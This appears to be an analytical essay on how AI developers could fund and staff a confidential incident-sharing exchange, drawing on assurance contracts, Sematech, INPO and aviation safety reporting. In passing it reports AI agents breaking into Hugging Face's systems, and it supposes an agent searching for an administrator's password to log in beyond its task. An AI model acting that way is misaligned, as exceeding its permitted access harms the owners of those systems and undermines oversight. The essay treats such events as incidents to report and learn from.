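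Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the problem with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A person who works on the dike alone loses 100 because the dike is too low to help. If everyone works, each gains 900, but a person who stays at home while the others build it gains 950. Tabarrok notes that even people who refused to free ride would hesitate to work on the dike if the others might not help.

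If the mayor announces that work will start only when enough people have come to the town hall, nobody risks losing 100. Residents still do better by staying at home while the others work, so the mayor might require every resident to sign, which leaves each of them a choice between 900 and nothing.

Even so, the firms may all decline to sign. A firm that expects the pledge to fall short sees nothing to gain by signing, and if signing has even a small cost, such as a legal review, it does better by not signing. If the others reason the same way, the pledge falls short as they expected. When the contract requires every firm to sign, a mistake by one firm is enough to make it fail.

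Crowdfunding sites that refund contributions when a campaign misses its target use the same kind of contract. *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019) reports that about 36 per cent of the 420,650 projects launched on Kickstarter by October 2018 had reached their targets. Of those that failed, 21 per cent raised nothing and another 63 per cent raised no more than a fifth of the target. Many were probably bad projects, but we would also expect this pattern if people avoid campaigns that others seem to be avoiding.

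Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a payment to everyone who pledged if the target is missed. Suppose the organiser of the exchange sets the target at eight members and promises each pledger 0.5 if fewer than eight sign. If signing costs 0.1 in legal fees, the choice looks like this:

| Other firms that pledge | Firm nets if it pledges | Firm nets if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0.4 | 0 |
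| 7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 0 |

Pledging is better for each firm in every row, so all ten firms pledge and the organiser pays nothing. The organiser's worst case is seven pledges, which would cost it 3.5. A guarantee that gives each member a net gain of 0.5 could cost 14, because members of a small exchange have already paid for their membership and the guarantor has to make up their loss. If the pledge fails, the firms have spent almost nothing.

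The bonus has to stay below each firm's gain at the target, which is 1 with eight members (before the legal fee). With a bonus of 2, firms that had already signed would prefer the campaign to fall one signature short, and might tell undecided firms so.

A disadvantage of pledges is that firms have to commit to an exchange that does not exist yet, and nobody learns anything from it until the target is met. A guarantee lets the exchange open with three members and improve while it recruits the rest. For a new kind of service, that may matter more than the difference in the worst case.

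### When outsiders can read the reports

The table assumes that only members see the reports. Tabarrok shows that pledging is then the best choice whatever the target, because a firm that refuses gets nothing. If the exchange publishes its lessons to everyone, firms again have a reason to free ride, because a firm outside an exchange of eight receives 8 while each member gains only 1.

Tabarrok proposes requiring all ten signatures. No firm can then free ride, because its refusal would stop the project. But this also means that a firm that dislikes the project for its own reasons could block it. The threat to cancel is also hard to believe, because if nine firms had signed, each would gain 2 from going ahead without the tenth, and a funder that wanted the exchange would be under pressure to let them.

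The contract is riskier for an organiser who does not know how much people value the project. Tabarrok considers an entrepreneur seeking a profit from people whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The most profitable target is about half the population, and the project goes ahead only half the time. If the population is large, the entrepreneur also has to offer a payment for failure about as large as the price charged for success. Success becomes much more likely if valuations are close together. The LessWrong essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts cannot raise much money in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

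Ten developers are easier to assess than a large anonymous population, but with so few firms, one wrong guess could cause the pledge to fail.

### Experiments with refund bonuses

Economists have tested refund bonuses, which are payments for failed pledges, mostly in laboratories. In theory, a well-designed bonus makes the project succeed, so nobody has to pay it. Cason and Zubrickas (2017) ran the first such experiment. Their paper, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, gives the main condition that total bonuses must not exceed the project's net value. They tried bonuses of 25, 50 and 75 per cent of each pledge, and projects succeeded less often when the bonus was very high.

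In the 2019 study, Cason and Zubrickas put 120 students into groups of ten. Each student drew a private value between 20 and 100 for a project that needed 300 experimental dollars, and the group had two minutes to raise the money. Everyone could see the running total. If the group missed the target, contributors got their money back, and in some rounds they also got a bonus of 10 or 20 per cent.

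The effect of the bonus depended on whether students had a choice of projects. With two projects, groups funded 30 per cent of them without a bonus, about half with a 10 per cent bonus and almost 60 per cent with a 20 per cent bonus. With only one project, they succeeded 58 per cent of the time without a bonus, and bonuses made no significant difference. Students who could watch the total rise apparently needed the extra reassurance only when they were dividing their attention between two projects.

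In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) then tried a 20 per cent bonus that covered only contributions from the first minute. They used two projects throughout and reused some of the earlier data.

| Offer | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed | Average bonuses per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
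| 20% bonus at any time | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% bonus for early contributions | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

The difference in success between the two bonuses could be due to chance, but the early bonus was clearly cheaper. When the bonus was available throughout, students tended to wait, and some projects failed because too few people contributed in the last few seconds. With the early bonus, groups had raised an average of 234 of the 300 by the halfway point, compared with about 165 in the other two cases. Students kept contributing in the second minute, when they could no longer earn a bonus.

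An organiser should budget for paying bonuses, because a third of the projects failed even with the better scheme, although in theory a worthwhile project should never have to pay one. Cason and colleagues calculated that if the target exceeded the project's true cost by about 10 per cent, a fundraiser would keep an average of 15.4 per project without bonuses, 16.4 with the early bonus and 3.1 with the bonus available throughout.

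Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) reached similar conclusions with a different design in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*. They wanted to raise money to pay farmers to delay harvesting, so that grassland birds could nest in their hayfields. In the laboratory, groups of five to seven people could fund up to six units of a good, and those who pledged at least a minimum amount got that amount as compensation if the unit wasn't funded. The compensation significantly increased the chance of success. Liu and colleagues also tested the contract with real donors for a ten-acre hayfield. Compensation again appeared to help, but the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

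Tabarrok, who invented the contract, still relies on laboratory evidence. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), he writes that he and his colleagues have tested refund bonuses in lab experiments "and they work!" The participants were students playing for about $25 each, who could contribute any amount to projects that were always worth funding. A developer, by contrast, has to choose whether to join at all, may doubt the exchange is worth having, and will take months rather than two minutes to decide.

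The experiments are still useful for choosing between designs. Bonuses helped when students had two projects, and a developer facing several competing proposals for an exchange or a testing standard is in a similar position. If there is only one serious proposal, publishing a running list of the firms that have signed might work almost as well as a bonus. Any bonus should go to firms that sign by an early date.

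### Silent members and doubtful payers

If a promise depends on the number of members, firms can easily defeat it by joining and contributing nothing. Suppose seven developers join the exchange but three never send a report. Each of the other four gets 3 from the others and pays 6, so it loses 3. The guarantor owes them nothing, because the exchange has reached seven members. If the guarantee counted only firms that contribute, the guarantor would cover each of the four firms' loss of 3, or 12 in total. Pledges should likewise commit firms to reporting, not just to joining.

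The guarantor can also underestimate what membership costs. If it overlooks legal exposure of 2 per firm, a firm that joins alone still loses 2, just as it would under a subsidy based on the same mistake. A guarantee covering the true shortfall could cost the guarantor as much as 20, if four or five firms joined.

Even a small doubt about payment weakens a guarantee, but an imperfect guarantee can still make a firm much more willing to join. Suppose a firm expects that either all nine others will join or none will. Without a guarantee, it joins only if it thinks the chance that all will join is more than two-thirds. With a guarantee it fully trusts, it loses nothing by joining. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the guarantor won't pay, it expects to lose 0.6 if no others join, so it joins if it thinks the chance that all will join is more than one-sixth.

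Developers may reasonably doubt a government's promise to cover losses in three years' time, because a legislature that approves money one year at a time cannot easily bind the next one. Tabarrok assumes that courts will enforce the contract, and compares the payment to a lottery prize. A government could make its promise more credible by depositing the maximum payment with an independent trustee at the start. The guarantee with a net gain of 0.5 would require a deposit of 14 for each year of cover, although the government expects to get it back. The pledge would require a single deposit of 3.5, which a foundation could also afford.

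Who bears the risk affects how developers read the offer. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more likely to offer refund bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them. Investors can then treat the offer as a sign of quality, and an experiment supported this. The sign is much weaker if the organiser of an exchange is promising someone else's money. A funder could ask the organiser to cover part of the guarantee, which would also give the organiser a reason to check that developers want the exchange before launching it.

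## Coordinated investment by AI developers, governments and funders

A conditional pledge can establish that enough firms will join an exchange, but the firms still have to decide who pays for the common parts and what each will contribute. With coordinated investment, several parties settle all of this in one agreement, which funds a common body and specifies what each must supply, such as a fee, a number of engineers or a report on every incident. Once the agreement binds them, none of them has to guess what the others will do. Firms outside the agreement can also see how large the network will be before they decide whether to join.

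### What the agreement has to settle

In the exchange of ten identical developers, membership costs each firm $6 million a year. Suppose $4 million of this pays for the firm's own work on its reports and $2 million is its share of a common body, which costs $20 million a year regardless of how many members it has. Each firm that leaves then raises the cost for those that stay. The table shows each member's net benefit in millions of dollars a year.

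| Members | Members pay the whole common cost | Government pays half | Government pays all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 6 | −2.3 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| 7 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Without public money, the exchange now needs eight members instead of seven. If the government pays half of the common cost, seven are enough, and the exchange can keep running after a resignation that would otherwise have closed it.

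The fee formula matters most for an anchor member. In the variation with one large developer, its reports are worth 4 to each other member, and it gets reports worth 9 from the rest. Many associations charge by revenue. If the large developer earns half the industry's revenue, it would pay 10 of the 20 in fees, and after spending 4 on its own reports it would be 5 worse off than if it stayed out. Capping any firm's fee at 3 would leave it 2 better off. The others would then pay about 1.9 each instead of 1.1, and each would still gain about 6.1.

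If every member firm has one vote, nine small firms can keep adding to a large developer's duties until it leaves. If votes are proportional to fees, a few large firms can write the rules for everyone. Requiring seven votes out of ten is a reasonable compromise, since any four firms can then block a change. Rules about which models need testing also affect companies that aren't members, so people who don't work for any member should probably get some of the votes on those rules.

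Late joiners should pay at least what the founders paid, or firms will have a reason to wait. The conditions of entry should be published and objective, so that founders can't use them to keep out a competitor. A notice period is the main protection when a firm leaves. With eight members and no public money, one resignation turns a gain of 0.5 for each remaining member into a loss of 0.9. If the departing firm owes its fee for another two years, the others have time to recruit a replacement. A much longer period would make firms nervous about joining.

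### Sematech

In 1987, 14 US chip makers that were losing ground to Japanese competitors founded a research consortium called Sematech. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it. Each member paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent engineers to the consortium's site in Austin, Texas.

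Relative to sales, the cap made membership cheaper for the largest firms and the minimum made it more expensive for the smallest. Three of the founders left in the early 1990s, after Sematech shifted its work from manufacturing processes towards helping suppliers of chip-making equipment. The consortium survived both their departure and the end of its regular federal funding in 1996, which its own board had proposed.

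Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, compared the research spending of Sematech members with that of other US chip makers. They reasoned that if Sematech committed firms to research they would otherwise neglect because competitors share the benefit, members' total research spending should rise. If it instead let firms share research that each would have done anyway, spending should fall. They estimated that Sematech reduced members' total spending by about $300 million a year.

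This suggests that members were mostly saving money by avoiding duplication. If so, they had good reason to pay for Sematech themselves, and the federal money may have bought little extra research. That money may still have helped start the consortium, which the estimate does not measure. Members also chose to join, so they may have differed from other chip makers in ways the comparison did not account for.

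A shared testing body could have the same effect on AI developers. If ten companies stop building ten versions of the same test, they will spend less on safety without any loss of safety, but they will also spend less if they use the shared body as an excuse to do less. Total spending won't show which has happened, so a government that matches developers' contributions should specify the work it expects from each of them.

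### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running nuclear plants, inspect them, and share lessons from accidents and near misses. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO.

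Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes much of this to the operators' shared reputation. The public and the regulator did not distinguish carefully between operators, so a second serious accident anywhere could have closed plants everywhere. A well-run company therefore had a strong interest in the safety of the country's worst-run plant. That interest alone would not have brought in every operator, because a badly run company could have stayed out and still benefited from the reputation the others were building.

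Insurance dealt with that problem. In 1980 the operators founded a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover the cost of long shutdowns. It made INPO membership a condition of cover, and INPO's ratings of a plant came to affect its premiums. A company that stayed out of INPO would therefore have lost valuable cover, however many others had joined. Suppose that membership of the ten-developer exchange costs each firm 6 a year, however few join. Insurance worth slightly more than 6 a year, available only to members, would make joining worthwhile even for a firm that was the only member, so the exchange would have no critical mass problem.

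Criticism from a private body like INPO also carries more weight when a government regulator can close the plant. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a harsh letter to the company's directors, and its top executives soon left.

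AI developers share a reputation to some extent. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident led to calls for the whole industry to slow down. But an AI developer might gain customers when a competitor has problems, whereas most US electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies and lost no customers by describing their weaknesses to one another. The largest AI developers can also probably bear most losses without an insurer. Business customers might come closer to what nuclear insurance did by requiring their AI suppliers to belong to an exchange.

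### What AI developers have built so far

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, which Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes. It covers three kinds of information:

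- flaws that someone could exploit, such as ways around a model's safeguards
- threats to the models themselves, such as a group trying to steal or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. For example, a recipient may use a competitor's report to improve its own threat detection, safeguards or safety tests, but not to make its products more capable in general. The Forum built legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Without this kind of common infrastructure, a new exchange would have to pay for its own.

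The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing arrangement is the closest existing one to a confidential incident exchange, and it began with six of the most important potential members. It has no separate category for incidents and near misses, although an agent that ignores its limits could count as a flaw. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the sharing with concrete security improvements, but it gives no examples and doesn't say how many reports were shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether the members contribute much. It hopes to admit other frontier developers and to share some information with governments.

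The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be more ambitious. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun talks before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees US brokerage firms.

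Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted to set up their AI safety organization with the government. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays reporting that the White House drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first.

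The planned Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how developers' voluntary promises apply in practice and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports industry concern that the Center lacks the money and expertise to test them properly. Paying for more government testing might therefore achieve some of the same aims without a new organisation.

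The three companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had apparently not announced a launch, a fee formula or who would pay. Membership was also undecided as of the September reports. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models (models that anyone can download and run) were expected to be left out of the first round of assessments, though the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

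A larger group, made up of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, has made a narrower commitment by signing an accord with the White House on internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Shared deadlines reduce each company's fear of going first. But the companies may hire six auditors with different methods before the Authority exists to accredit them, and each auditor that builds its own method will be a little harder to bring into a common standard.

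Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for weaknesses. Neither company would keep the other's data. Two companies can maintain such an arrangement without giving a third any reason to join.

The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched in December 2026, require much less of their supporters. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. Because supporting them costs almost nothing, a company's support is poor evidence that it would pay for a common body.

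Governments can also organise the network themselves. In July 2026 the US government set up a group in which leading AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy networks, share software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems have found. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the participants will coordinate their responses to avoid duplicating work. The group includes developers of open models, though the White House did not name them. A presidential order directed the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the national cyber director to arrange the group, so no company had to organise the others.

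The group is a useful precedent for membership, but it does not yet exchange reports of AI failures. A developer would be much less willing to report that its own agent had broken into a hospital's systems than to report a flaw in the hospital's software. The flaw is somebody else's mistake, and reporting it may even advertise how capable the developer's model is.

### Two half-complete networks

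Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026. Its nearly 40 founding members include Microsoft, SpaceX, Cisco, Adobe, SAP and the Linux Foundation, but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* points out. These are the three companies planning the Authority.

| Body | Reported participants | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
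|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Share flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Signed in March 2025 and in use |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Set standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Planned |
| US coordination group | AI developers, essential services, federal agencies | Share software vulnerabilities that AI finds | Set up in July 2026 |
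| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Cisco and more than 30 others | Build open-source security tools | Announced in July 2026 |

Two exchanges can both fail where a single one would have succeeded. Suppose again that membership costs each firm 6 a year, whatever the size of the exchange. If the ten identical developers split into two exchanges of five, each firm receives reports worth 4, pays 6 and loses 2, so both exchanges shrink. In a single exchange, each firm would have gained 3.

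The split looks different if the most valuable members are all on one side. Suppose three of the ten members are large developers whose reports are worth 4 to every other member, and the remaining seven firms' reports are worth 1.

| | Each large developer nets | Each other firm nets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exchanges, of three and seven | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| One exchange of ten | 9 | 12 | 111 |

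The three large developers can sustain an exchange on their own. The other seven only break even on theirs, and it collapses if one of them leaves. The large developers would gain from merging the exchanges too, but theirs already works and they may not want to help their competitors. This split seems more likely for AI than both exchanges failing at once.

The Authority and the Alliance are not direct substitutes at present. The Alliance builds tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and a company can benefit from an open-source tool even if few others use it. The two could conflict over incident reporting, because the Authority plans its own reporting rules and an Nvidia-led group has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Kevin Kirkwood of the security firm Exabeam told Infosecurity Magazine that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table".

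The networks could get most of the benefit without merging. If two exchanges of five firms each agreed to share all their reports, every firm would again receive reports worth 9. The exchanges would need the same definitions and confidentiality rules, and each would have to trust the other's members not to leak. Microsoft is well placed to propose such an agreement because it belongs to both the Forum and the Alliance. A funder could also make its money conditional on an agreement, which would probably be cheaper than paying companies to switch networks.

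### Antitrust law and the request for a waiver

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, particularly agreements to produce less. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes how, in October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

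AI companies can reasonably argue that antitrust law makes it risky to agree on a slowdown. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a plan by competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act has courts weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and it limits damages for ventures that notify the authorities, but it does not make them immune. Private companies can sue as well as the government, so an official's public support does not remove the risk. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a developer to stay out of even a legal agreement.

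Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, takes the opposite view. His agency enforces antitrust law, and he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulations can make it expensive for new companies to enter the market, and an exemption would let the existing ones cooperate behind that barrier. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request a ruse.

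Ferguson had told an audience in August that competition among model developers was "pretty ferocious", as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported. Both sides can cite this. Fierce competition makes it harder for one developer to slow down alone, which is Amodei's reason for wanting coordination, but it also means customers have more to lose if developers stop competing.

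Developers disagree about what they need. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said he did not think the three companies needed a waiver to talk about safety. In *AI #188*, thezvi reads the White House accord as permission for developers to meet and agree on safety standards, though an accord does not change the law. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether an agreement to slow or coordinate releases needs special protection.

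An incident exchange can probably go ahead without a waiver. The Justice Department will review a planned venture and say whether it intends to challenge it, and Mondaq notes reports that officials were considering new guidance. An exchange could request a review and describe exactly what its members would share. Members should keep prices, customers and release dates out of their reports, and decide independently how to act on what they learn.

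The organisers should also keep the exchange legally separate from any agreement on the pace of development. If one body managed both, a lawsuit over a slowdown could expose the incident reports or shut down the exchange, and companies that oppose a slowdown would have good reason not to join.

### Whether the founders write rules against open models

According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will have little say in its standards. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, made a related objection to Amodei's proposal, arguing that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" must not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

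The founders could disadvantage open models without mentioning them. If a rule requires developers to monitor all use of a model, or to be able to withdraw it after release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can comply, but a developer whose users have downloaded the model cannot. Audit fees could also disadvantage small companies. An audit that costs $5 million is a minor expense for Google but might consume a start-up's whole safety budget.

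The reported plan gives some evidence against the charge, because if Meta and most open-model developers are outside the first assessments, the founders will initially impose the costs on themselves. Meta is also absent partly by choice, since Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should take responsibility for its own products. ETV Bharat reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-backed standards body in July, before the September debate about a waiver.

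Open models also raise a safety problem. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 told Infosecurity Magazine that once a model runs in isolation, its user can modify, remove or replace its safety controls. A stricter rule for such a model might be justified even if it benefits the founders commercially. The Alliance replies that defenders need capable open models too. Hugging Face had to use an open Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because the safety filters on US alternatives interfered with its work.

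It is too early to judge the charge, because the Authority has published no rules. Once it does, it would be sensible to check whether each rule requires a safety result or a particular method. For example, a rule might limit how often a model helps with a cyberattack after ordinary attempts to remove its safeguards. That limit would apply to every developer, though developers of open models might find it harder to meet. A requirement to log every conversation would exclude open models regardless of their risk. Governments could refuse to rely on the standards unless open-model developers and independent experts had votes on them.

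### Paying for the network after launch

A government can pay to set up a shared body and later stop funding it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each publicly known software flaw an identifying number, so that security teams know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a non-profit, runs it under a contract with the US government. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended it for 11 months at the last moment.

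The programme was far past critical mass and no user wanted to leave, but it nearly stopped because almost all of its money came from one customer. Members of its board announced a new foundation to seek a wider range of funders, and some European organisations promoted alternatives. These alternatives could make the system more robust, but they would make it less useful if they issued incompatible numbers.

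The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) helps US states, cities, schools and other public bodies share warnings of cyberattacks. About 18,000 organisations belonged to it, and basic membership was free because the federal government paid much of the cost. CISA cut about $10 million of the centre's funding in March 2025 and ended the remaining agreement on 30 September. The non-profit that runs the centre then introduced membership fees based on the size of each member's budget.

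A small town may refuse to pay even a low fee, though such members need the warnings most. If it leaves, the other members also lose reports of attacks on small towns. Introducing a fee late can therefore shrink a network back towards its critical mass, so organisers who expect to charge eventually should tell members early what the fee will be.

The table compares four ways to raise $20 million a year for the common body.

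| Source | What it would take | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Single payer | $20 million from one agency or foundation | One decision can end the funding |
| Member fees | $2 million from each of ten firms | Each departure raises the others' fees |
| Levy | 0.02 per cent of revenue, if the companies covered earn $100 billion | It needs legislation, and a poor service keeps its income |
| Endowment | $500 million, if the body spends 4 per cent a year | It is hard to raise, and users have little influence |

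Member fees are a good way to fund an exchange of frontier developers, because the developers get much of the benefit and can easily afford $2 million. They should commit for several years and stagger their renewal dates. A foundation or government could add a $20 million reserve, which would give the exchange a year to replace a lost funder, compared with the one day that MITRE's warning allowed.

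A body that certifies models or auditors needs more independence from the companies it judges. If three developers provide most of its income, it will be reluctant to fail one of their models, because that developer might stop paying. A levy avoids this, because developers would owe the money whatever the verdict. Until a legislature passes one, the body could charge non-refundable fees several years in advance.

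## Getting developers to contribute to incident-sharing systems

An incident exchange can have many members and a secure income but still receive no reports. In the ten-developer exchange, each firm pays $2 million a year towards the common body and spends $4 million on its own reports. If that $4 million pays for five reports a year, each report costs its author $800,000 and is worth $200,000 to each of the nine other members, or $1.8 million in total. The author gets none of that value, because it already knows what happened.

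A member that files nothing can still read the other members' 45 reports. It gains $9 million from them and pays only the $2 million fee, for a net gain of $7 million, compared with $3 million for a member that files its five reports. If all ten firms file nothing, each loses its $2 million fee.

Paying firms to join does not change this choice. The first firm in the divide-and-conquer scheme would receive $6 million for joining, and it could pay the fee, write nothing and keep $4 million.

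### From an event to a lesson

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a database during a test. The agent searches for an administrator's password, finds one and tries to log in, but the password has expired. Nothing breaks and nobody outside the company notices.

Before a developer can share an incident, someone has to find it among thousands of logged runs and work out what the agent was doing. Developers would do some of this searching even without an incident-sharing system, because it lets them correct the agent before release. They have less reason to look for the agent's failed attempts.

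Lawyers then decide whether the report can leave the company. Companies often run sensitive investigations through their lawyers so that they can withhold the findings from opponents in court. US courts generally hold that a company gives up this protection if it shows the findings to an outsider. The legal review benefits the company but delays the warning to everyone else.

The engineers write up the event in the exchange's format and submit it. An analyst removes names, dates and product details, and the developer checks that competitors will not recognise the event. Anonymising the report protects the developer, but it can remove facts readers need. For example, if only one company sells a database agent, the analyst may have to delete the word "database".

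The analyst then compares the report with others and may ask the developer for more logs. If four other companies have seen agents use passwords they found by accident, the exchange can recommend a test for that behaviour. Members get the recommendation, and so do outsiders if the exchange publishes it. The table divides the $800,000 among these steps.

| Step | Cost to the reporter | Who benefits |
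|---|---|---|
| Detection, beyond what the firm would do for itself | $200,000 | The reporter, and later other members |
| Legal review | $300,000, and a written record that may reach a court | The reporter |
| Writing and submission | $200,000 | Other members |
| Removal of identifying detail | $50,000 to check the edited version | The reporter |
| Analysis | $50,000 to answer questions | All members |
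| Return to members | No further work, but competitors get the lesson | Other members, and outsiders if the lesson is public |

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, outside researchers who report flaws often find that developers keep several inboxes for different kinds of report and ask for different information. A researcher who finds a flaw in five companies' models has to report it to each company separately. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form and a central organisation to pass reports on to everyone affected. That would save the researcher most of the work, but it would do little for a developer worried mainly about lawsuits.

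### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The best-known confidential exchange is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

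The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most of the people who used it. Pilots were still reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA had NASA, which cannot punish pilots, take over receiving and analysing the reports. The FAA still pays for the system.

NASA's analysts can call a reporter to clear up details. They then remove the identifying information and return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it can record the violation but waives the fine or suspension. To qualify, the reporter must have filed within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

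NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and more than 8,000 a month in recent ones, for a total of over two million. Reports can rise because people trust the system more or because more is going wrong, so the count is a poor measure of how safe flying is. NASA uses the reports mainly to identify hazards.

CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay by the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina, gives a typical example. Another radio call drowned out part of an air traffic control instruction, and Accascina thought he had permission to enter airspace that the controller had told him to avoid. He flew through a corner of it and reported himself. The next pilot to mishear such an instruction might encounter another aircraft.

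Accascina lost little by filing, and the protection went to him personally. An engineer who finds an incident at an AI company gets no comparable benefit, and the lawyers who could block the report must consider the whole company's exposure. An exchange that copied NASA's confidentiality but offered no equivalent of the waiver would lack much of what motivates pilots to file.

The waiver is also valuable because controllers can see an aircraft stray on radar, so a pilot who says nothing may be penalized anyway. Justin Flores made this point in a comment on the CircleID essay, adding that the public learned of the summer's AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. A developer gains little from immunity for an event that nobody else could have discovered. Outside access to a developer's logs would make immunity more attractive, because others would be more likely to discover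 an incident the developer didn't report.

### Many members and few contributors

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service, which started in 2016, had advantages that most AI exchanges lack. It was free, and participants' computers could exchange signs of attack, such as the address of a malicious server, without anyone writing a report. Sharing these signs is also much less embarrassing than reporting that one's own agent misbehaved.

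The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) has reviewed the service repeatedly. The table shows figures from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
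| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
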